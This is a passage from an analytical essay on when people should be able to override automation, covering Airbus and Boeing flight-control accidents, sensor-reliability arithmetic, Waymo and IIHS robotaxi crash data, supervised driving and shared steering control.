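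The newer aircraft lose control less often, but envelope protection may not be the only reason. Airbus also credits training, regulation and safety culture, although these benefit older aircraft too. Newer aircraft may also go to richer airlines with better maintenance and more experienced crews. Fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft veers off or overruns the runway, offer a rough comparison because envelope protection does little to prevent them. They fell by 60% between the two generations. If everything other than envelope protection had also cut loss of control by 60%, the rate would have fallen to 40% of its old level. It fell to 9%, so envelope protection would account for a further cut of about three quarters. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the other causes, because Airbus attributes part of the fall in runway excursions to technology of its own.

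A second problem with the category is that Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents due primarily to the failure of a system or component, including failures of design. An accident caused by the protection software could therefore be counted in another category. The totals are somewhat reassuring, because generation 4 also has the lower fatal accident rate from all causes, at 0.04 per million flights against 0.14.

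None of this shows that hard limits are better than soft ones. Airbus places the Boeing 777 and 787 in generation 4, so the 91% reduction covers both designs, and soft-limit aircraft also had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last decade. But they account for a small part of that record, because Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. At generation 3's rate, the remaining 21%, which includes Embraer, Comac and Sukhoi jets as well as Boeings, would have had two or three such accidents in a decade, and the chance of having none would have been about 7%.

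Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists four hull losses for the 777, two of them fatal, and none for the 787. It leaves out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025 because nobody has yet determined the cause. These counts cover accidents from all causes and are too small to show much about the effect of flight control limits.

The same tally shows little difference between the original A320 family and its direct competitor, the 737-600 to -900, which lacks fly-by-wire envelope protection. The A320 family has lost 0.17 aircraft per million departures and the 737s have lost 0.16. For fatal hull losses, the rates are 0.07 and 0.08. The comparison puts the A320 at a disadvantage because it entered service about a decade earlier. Loss of control also caused only about a third of fatal accidents in the last 20 years, so even a large benefit could be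 undetectable with only 14 fatal hull losses for the A320 family and 11 for the 737s. Even so, the 91% is not a measure of the difference in safety between an A320 and a 737 of similar age.

### When the pilot does the damage

A clear case of a pilot breaking an aircraft is American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600 that took off from New York on 12 November 2001. After it flew into the wake of a Boeing 747, the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other several times within a few seconds. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that his inputs were unnecessary and excessive. The contributing factors it listed were the airline's training and the design of the rudder system, which responded strongly to small and light pedal movements.

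The A300-600 predates Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, but it already had a device that set a hard limit on how far the rudder could move, with less movement allowed at higher speeds. The device did not account for reversals. When a pilot reverses the rudder after it has swung the nose to one side, the force from the rudder adds to the force of air already striking the fin at an angle. Several rhythmic reversals produced about twice the greatest load that engineers had expected the fin to meet in service.

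A limit on reversals would have saved the aircraft. It is much less clear that the limits on a modern Airbus would have, because SKYbrary describes the computers as preventing excessive forces in pitch and roll, and this was a yaw problem. Boeing's approach might also have helped, because pedals that became much heavier would have been harder to push to the stops by reflex. The accident is good evidence that pilots can do fatal damage within seconds, but a hard limit covers only the actions its designers foresaw, and the designers had not foreseen this one.

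US Airways flight 1549 is a mixed case. On 15 January 2009, the flight's A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger quickly started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, which kept the electrical system running and the aircraft in normal law. He judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

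Just above the water, Sullenberger's aircraft was slower than he had intended, and its angle-of-attack protection was active. The protection let him pull the stick fully back without stalling, which the NTSB counted as a benefit. But in the last seconds, a software feature that damps slow pitching motions also reduced his nose-up commands. The aircraft hit the water hard enough to break open the rear fuselage. Sullenberger has argued that he could have touched down more gently without the damping feature.

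With a soft limit, the pilot could have used the rest of the wing's lift, and he had enough feel for the aircraft that he might have done it well. He might also have stalled a few metres above the river and dropped onto it. The hard limit was probably better, because a soft one would have risked many lives for a softer impact in an accident that everybody survived. Software without the damping would have been better still. The pilot's decision to land on the river, which no software would have made, mattered more than either kind of limit.

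### When the protection drops out

Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, crashed after it lost its hard limits. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls went from normal to alternate law, in which the aircraft had no protection against a stall. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute. He kept pulling back for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

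The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most, and if the crew had held their usual pitch and thrust, the flight would have continued. But the automation also contributed to the accident. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

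An aircraft whose stall protection depended only on the angle-of-attack vanes, which had not iced up, would probably have survived. A Boeing 777's limits might not have helped either, because the aircraft also loses envelope protection when it reverts to secondary mode. But its two control columns move together, so the other pilot would have seen and felt the column being held back. The two sticks in an Airbus move separately, and that night neither the other co-pilot nor the captain, who returned from his rest during the stall, understood in time what the pilot was doing.

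This crash supports arguments both for and against hard limits. In normal law, the same pilot pulling back on the stick would not have stalled the aircraft. But people cite the crash against hard limits because pilots who normally fly inside them may not recognise a stall at altitude or know how to recover. That is a fair concern, though aircraft without these limits also stall.

### When the software acts on false data

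Qantas flight 72, another A330, was cruising over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008 when it pitched down violently, and did so again a few minutes later. More than 100 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. One of the aircraft's three air data units was sending out brief false spikes in the angle of attack. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article by a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, summarises the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. After discarding a spike, the flight computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they accepted a new spike at the end of that interval as genuine. They then commanded the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

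The captain correctly pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first, and for a moment he could not override the system's error. A soft limit would have been better here, provided the false data only made the controls heavier, because a pilot could have overcome the extra force. Passengers without seat belts might still have hit the ceiling before he reacted. Airbus redesigned the way the software processes angle-of-attack data.

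The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX is not fly-by-wire in the way the 777 is, but Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In both accidents, that sensor gave a falsely high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

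The pilots could counter MCAS, at least in principle. Thumb switches on the control column moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Two switches beside the throttles cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over to his first officer, who did less to counter it, and they lost control. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and used the cut-off switches, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

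A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-off switches and flew on to Jakarta. The pilots on all three flights with the fault had the power to stop the software, but two of the flights crashed. People can catch such an error only if they identify it in time, so an override that depends on recognising an undocumented system is a poor one.

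The original MCAS had far too much authority for software that relied on a single sensor. A design that compared both sensors and did nothing when they disagreed would very probably have prevented both crashes, whether or not the pilots could override it. Boeing later changed MCAS to do this, to act only once per event, and never to push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column.

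### JetBlue 1230 and the radiation dispute

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from anyone. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened during a switch between two flight control computers, the A320's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

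The pilots had nothing to override, because the computer made the error and corrected it before a person could have done much. Switching to direct control, as a 777 pilot can, would not have helped within five seconds either. A computer that checked its own output before moving the elevator would have led to a better outcome.

On 28 November Airbus warned airlines about a fault in one combination of ELAC hardware and software, ELAC B with L104. In the worst case, according to the alert quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the fault could move the elevator enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft. The same day, the European regulator EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the computers before the next passenger flight. The action affected about 6,000 aircraft, after an upset on one flight exposed a possible common-cause failure in all of them. Castanet's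 *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported that American Airlines expected the repair to take about two hours on many aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for it.

Airbus blamed radiation and told the public that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight control data. A high-energy particle that strikes a memory chip can turn a 0 into a 1, which engineers call a single event upset. According to SIDC, Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out every other cause.

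Space-weather scientists objected to the word "solar". Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey called the solar radiation that day unremarkable and suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, in remarks reprinted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. SIDC agrees, because no burst of solar protons was under way. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN aviation agency's regional office, states that solar radiation levels were elevated at the time, but it gives no measurement, and the scientists' account is more convincing.

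Failures caused by cosmic rays would be scattered, because the rays strike individual aircraft at different times. A solar storm raises radiation for thousands of aircraft in the same hours, so if the software is vulnerable, several might pitch down on the same day. On 11 and 12 November, a storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. Airlines had not yet replaced the software, but SIDC reports no second pitch-down. This is weak evidence that a particle strike has to coincide with something else, perhaps the switch from one computer to the other, to cause an upset.

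A particle also cannot fully explain why the L104 software let a corrupted value reach the elevator when the previous version apparently did not. At the storm's peak, experts estimated about 60 memory errors an hour per gigabyte, which is one every 17 hours or so for a computer with one megabyte of memory. Designers protect against such errors, usually with error detection and correction, according to a newsletter from SCSC (2026), a British club for safety engineers. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) could not see how new software would make a computer more susceptible, unless somebody had removed protective code that was in the earlier version. Another message in that discussion suggested that a condition in the new code might be more vulnerable than anything before it. The message linked to a FlightGlobal article,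 warning that some of it might be misleading. The article tied the grounding to an update designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. If the article is right about the update's purpose, a change meant to improve that protection introduced the fault.

The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 29 January 2026. They cite Airbus's concern about the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor" and do not mention radiation (text reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports, 2025). Investigators had examined the computers at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components for testing. The NTSB described its investigation as ongoing and appears not to have published a final report by October 2026.

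### How reliable the sensors have to be

The break-even rule applies to envelope protection with the roles reversed, because the machine overrides the person. A hard limit improves safety if it prevents more crashes by blocking bad commands than it causes by acting on false data. Airbus's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Generation 3 aircraft still have 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. If envelope protection removes 91% of these, it prevents about 0.055 accidents per million flights, or one per 18 million flights.

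The limit therefore does more harm than good if it causes more than one fatal accident in 18 million flights. Generation 4 aircraft have made 293 million flights since 1988, so about 16 such accidents would have cancelled the benefit. The false commands on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230 injured more than 120 people in total but killed no one. The 737 MAX is far above the break-even rate. Boeing puts it at 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, all from the two MCAS crashes, which is about five times the rate that full envelope protection could be expected to prevent.

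Whether a design can reach one in 18 million depends on how it combines its sensors. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000. Software that acts on a single sensor then makes 100 false interventions per million flights, and it breaks even only if fewer than one in 1,800 of them is fatal. With three sensors and a majority vote, two must be wrong in the same direction to cause a false intervention. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², or 0.03 per million flights, which would be acceptable even if every case were fatal.

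But sensors on one aircraft can fail together, for example because they fly through the same ice. If 1% of sensor failures affect all of them at once, false interventions rise more than 30-fold, to about 1.03 per million flights. Fewer than one in 19 of these interventions could then be fatal. Adding a fourth identical sensor would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Voting also doesn't help against faults like those on Qantas 72, where the software accepted a faulty unit's data even though the other two units were working.

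Engineers can reduce the risk of sensors failing together by combining types that work on different principles, since ice in a pitot tube does not necessarily stop an angle-of-attack vane. When the sensors still disagree, the software has to either keep enforcing a limit that may be false or return full control to the pilots. Airbus generally returns control, which is sensible, but the crash of Air France 447 shows how dangerous that can be when the crew have hardly ever flown the aircraft without the limits. An airline that relies on hard limits therefore has to keep training its pilots to fly without them.

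## Cars without a driver and cars with a supervising driver

Airlines can retrain their pilots in simulators, but most motorists never train again after their driving test. A driver in traffic also has only seconds to deal with a failure, while a pilot in cruise often has minutes. Carmakers that want to reduce the driver's control can either build cars that need no driver or keep the driver as a supervisor.

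Engineers sort these systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Level 3, which is rare, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car needs no supervision, but it drives itself only under certain conditions, for example within a mapped area.

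### Waymo's crash record

The largest record of driving without a driver comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. A later Waymo release covers 271.3 million miles through June, with nearly the same results. The last two columns below follow from Waymo's percentages and estimates of crashes avoided.

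| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

Both Waymo's figures and the human benchmark include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then weight each part of a county by the miles Waymo drives there, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more often.

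They also count crashed vehicles per mile for both Waymo and human drivers. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

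Finally, people don't report every injury crash, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate by about 47%. The estimate is national and may not fit each city, but Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes without the correction. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks don't include this correction.

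The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore largely due to the very high human rate there. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction, 65%, but even there Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were nearly three times too high.

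It is fairer to object that the comparison includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites insurance research in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's advantage would be smaller against sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, since all kinds of drivers are on the road now. A careful driver who takes a robotaxi instead of driving reduces their risk by less than 82%.

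A car can obey the rules very consistently and still be hard for other drivers to anticipate. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far that year. A robotaxi can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, though it may surprise that driver by stopping. After a crash in Denver in August 2026, two drivers said a Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and the police cited the driver who had been following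 too closely.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), finds that the cars had 68% fewer crashes, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police.

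To select those crashes, the researchers first removed duplicate records and incidents that were not real crashes. This left 736 crashes, from several companies, that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted a crash with a deployed airbag as reportable, but not one where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos.

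Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, compared with about 4 per million for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure leaves out the many crashes that people should report but don't. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

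The two counts differ much more for individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it was based on few miles. In San Francisco, part of the gap between IIHS's 35% and Waymo's 90% must arise because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's adjustment for dense districts may explain some of the rest.

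IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on crash reports from the companies and on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. The other companies don't publish their mileage, so no one can calculate how often their cars crash. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Why 271 million miles say little about deaths

Westword describes three fatal collisions involving Waymos. In two, human drivers struck an empty Waymo from behind, once while it was stopped in traffic and once while it was slowing to turn. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them against a Waymo. The robotaxi was apparently not at fault in any of the three.

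American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would cause 3.4 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The matching count for Waymo is two deaths, which excludes the Dallas crash because it happened after those miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average drivers, a count of two or fewer would occur about a third of the time. Two deaths are compatible with any true rate between about 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the human rate to about twice it.

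The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's rate counts every death in a crash involving one of its cars. Better data on human drivers would not narrow the range much, because the uncertainty comes from having only two deaths. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, showing this with 95% confidence would typically take about 1.3 billion miles, which is about five years away at the pace of spring 2026.

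Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own product can't substitute for more miles of real driving. The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence, although deaths may not have fallen as much. Waymo's definition of a serious crash implies that two of its three serious crashes were fatal.

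### Freeways and remote helpers

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company issued a recall over the problem, had no finished remedy, and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. A second recall, over intersections where police direct traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

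Waymo's figures also include little driving in snow, because the cities in its data get hardly any. The evidence for removing the driver is therefore strong for surface streets in five mostly warm metropolitan areas and weak elsewhere.

Even without a driver, a Waymo can request information from a remote human assistant when it encounters something it can't easily interpret. Unlike a Level 2 driver, the assistant doesn't watch the road continuously, so vigilance is less of a problem. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand a scene they have only just started looking at.

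Remote assistance failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Under the break-even rule, this was a false override. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so they were hardly a better safeguard. Nobody was hurt.

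Remote help can also be delayed when many cars request it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but the outage also caused a spike in requests for help. Waymo acknowledged, in a statement carried in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, that the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion.

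In a hypothetical example, 15 assistants support 1,000 cars. Each car needs help once every 100 minutes, and each answer takes one minute. That makes 10 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle comfortably. If a power cut means that each moving car needs help every five minutes, the assistants can keep only 15 × 5 = 75 cars moving, and the other 925 wait in the street.

Waymo responded by making its cars rely less on people. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company updated its whole fleet with information about regional outages so that cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually confusing.

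### Drivers who supervise

A Level 2 car relies on the driver to notice its mistakes. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, reports that almost 30% of people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object on the road. The column cites this as an example of people trusting machines too much. The result implies that a little over 70% caught the failure in that test. Because the failure was arranged and may happen much less often on ordinary roads, the result does not give a crash rate.

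The best-known death involving a car with a supervising driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat behind the wheel to monitor it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reports that investigators named distraction and overreliance on the automation as key causes of this crash and several Tesla crashes. It also quotes the judgement that the automation misperceived a situation that a human driver would very probably have understood.

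The more often a car errs, the more reliably its supervisor has to catch the errors. Guy Mangiamele, who directs a car-testing firm, thinks a system like Tesla's will get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles, as quoted in CarScoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. American drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, counted per vehicle. If every error the supervisor missed caused such a crash, and nothing else did, the supervisor would need the following catch rates to match the crash rate of people driving themselves.

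| Miles between errors | Errors per million miles | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96.7% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 67% |
| 300,000 | 3.3 | about 0% |

Most missed errors don't end in a crash, so the real requirements are lower than the table's. If one in ten did, a catch rate of 67% would be enough at 10,000 miles between errors. The table still shows why a better system can be more dangerous. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that errs every 1,000 miles sees an error every month and will probably keep watching for them. At 10,000 miles between errors, he sees about one a year. The required catch rate is only three percentage points lower, but his actual catch rate may drop by far more. By the table's assumptions, a driver with the 70% catch rate from the Volvo test would do worse than an unassisted driver until errors were about 90,000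 miles apart.

Supervisors can also lose track of what the car is doing. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, bent down to pick up his phone, mistakenly believing the system was engaged. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and he broke several bones. De Winter and colleagues call this a loss of mode awareness, and it becomes more likely when a system has many modes and switches between them by itself. By contrast, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who sees badly at night says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. These two stories don't show whether supervised cars crash more or less often than others.

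The evidence that automation prevents crashes is much stronger for systems that intervene only in an emergency than for systems that steer and keep distance continuously. According to Waymo's review of the research, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. It may act less than a second before a collision, and drivers don't count on it to stop the car, so it adds a check without making them less attentive. For continuous systems, De Winter and colleagues noted in 2022 that the arguments rested mainly on simulator studies, and they called for data from real driving. Crash data for Level 2 cars would also have to separate the effect of continuous steering from that of emergency braking in the same car, and supervised miles from miles driven by hand, since many people probably use the automation on the easiest roads.

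### The cliff edge and shared control

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, conclude that designers should avoid partially automating a task that requires conscious control. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, the driver keeps the whole task until automation can take all of it over with perfect reliability. Carmakers have instead automated each part of driving as soon as they could, which leaves the driver with the tasks they could not automate, the problem Bainbridge described. Young and Stanton make an exception for narrow functions that need little thought or exceed human abilities, such as stability control.

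An alternative to automating a driving task is to use the same sensors to inform the driver. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and was developed partly because more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. If drivers struggle to judge how fast they are closing on a vehicle, the car could display that information and leave the braking to them. Brighter or better-placed brake lights might even be enough, without any automation.

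One objection to waiting is that more people will die in the meantime. Young and Stanton cite a model by Kalra and Groves in which driverless cars only slightly safer than people save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but they doubt that such models allow for the human-factors problems of automation. That is a good reply for cars that need supervisors, whose lapses could cancel the gain, but not for cars without supervisors, because those cars' crash records already include nearly everything that goes wrong.

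Requiring perfect reliability also seems a mistake, because Waymo's cars fail in various ways and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. In 2023 Young and Stanton expected it to take several decades before automation could handle driving with no human fallback. They may be right about driving everywhere, but Waymo had already done it in a few cities by restricting where its cars drive instead of giving each car a supervisor. This preserves the sound part of the principle, that no one in the car should have to take over at short notice.

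The driver and the machine can also steer at the same time. De Winter and colleagues contrast this shared control with traded control, in which the driver and the machine take turns. In the version they discuss, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel towards the software's planned path. The driver can feel which way the system is steering, and can follow it or push against it without switching it off.

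The three researchers wrote the paper as a debate, having argued the matter in front of their students for ten years. Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation, because as long as they are responsible when it fails, they need to already have their hands and attention on the task. In a simulator experiment from 2008, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, and all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

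De Winter replies that a failure at such a moment is very rare, while the everyday benefits of sharing control are small. On a narrow road in one study, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with the guiding force and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which may cancel out the safety gain. And if the car starts to overtake when the driver doesn't want to, the two push the wheel in opposite directions.

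His best evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He assumes software that steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest. In 1,000 emergencies, the software acting alone would crash 10 times. If the driver shared control, the car would crash 55 times with a strong guiding force on the wheel and 228 times with a weak one. Sharing control prevents some of the 10 crashes the software would cause alone, but drivers cause many more in the 990 emergencies it would have handled correctly.

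The experiments favour different designs because they test different situations. Dodging a pedestrian within a second is near the limit of human ability, and Abbink accepts that a machine should act alone there. Holding a lane when the sensors fail is easy for someone who is already steering. Petermeijer, who weighs the two positions, argues that the choice should depend on how predictable the surroundings are and how much warning the car can give. Traded control suits simple roads. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres an hour and was designed to give the driver ten seconds' notice. At that speed the car covers 167 metres in ten seconds, so it has to recognise a situation it can't handle from at least that far away. In city traffic it often can't do so that early, and Petermeijer would keep the driver's hands on or near the wheel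 there.

His account is plausible, although he calls his performance curves hypothetical and concedes that a driver holding the wheel may still be thinking about something else. Shared control is probably the better choice for a car that still needs its driver to catch sudden errors on complicated roads. But it removes most of the convenience people buy automation for, since they can't let go of the wheel or look away.

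### One update for every car

A person who makes a mistake at the wheel may learn from it, but other drivers don't. Skill also fades with disuse, which matters because a driver who has to take over from a failing car doesn't have time to warm up. Researchers have little direct evidence of skill loss in automated driving, but in a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level were worse at it for about the first 15 minutes after a break of one to two years.

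Engineers can learn from one car's mistake and correct the whole fleet, but they can also introduce a new mistake into every car. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes both. A feature in Waymo's cars had long kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Neither the feature nor the release was obviously dangerous alone, but together they caused a fault that was present in all 3,067 vehicles.

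Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. By then police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. No campaign could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days, let alone confirm that each had learned the lesson.

Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 2025. Waymo answered that its cars had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*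 (2026) reports. The car that passed a bus on a remote assistant's advice in January already had the new software, so updating the cars can fail to prevent an error that is partly human.

Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage from a bad update, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Twelve citations in about 50 days among 3,067 cars is one for every 12,800 days that a single car drives. A trial with 100 cars would have run for about four months, on average, before the first citation. Many violations go uncited, so careful monitoring would have found the fault sooner. Still, some faults will appear only after the whole fleet has the update.

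When engineers have no correction ready, they can still restrict all the cars at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in Waymo's cars, which might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road and then drive into the water. In spring 2026, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA confirmed that every affected car had the new restrictions by 20 April. Regulators could also restrict a fleet whose fault is still unexplained, provided the company reports its incidents promptly and in full.

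## Judges who override a risk-scoring algorithm

Judges deciding on bail have a file in front of them and make the final decision in every case, so the quality of their judgement matters more than their vigilance. Drivers who supervise a car, by contrast, often fail because they have stopped watching or have too little time to react.

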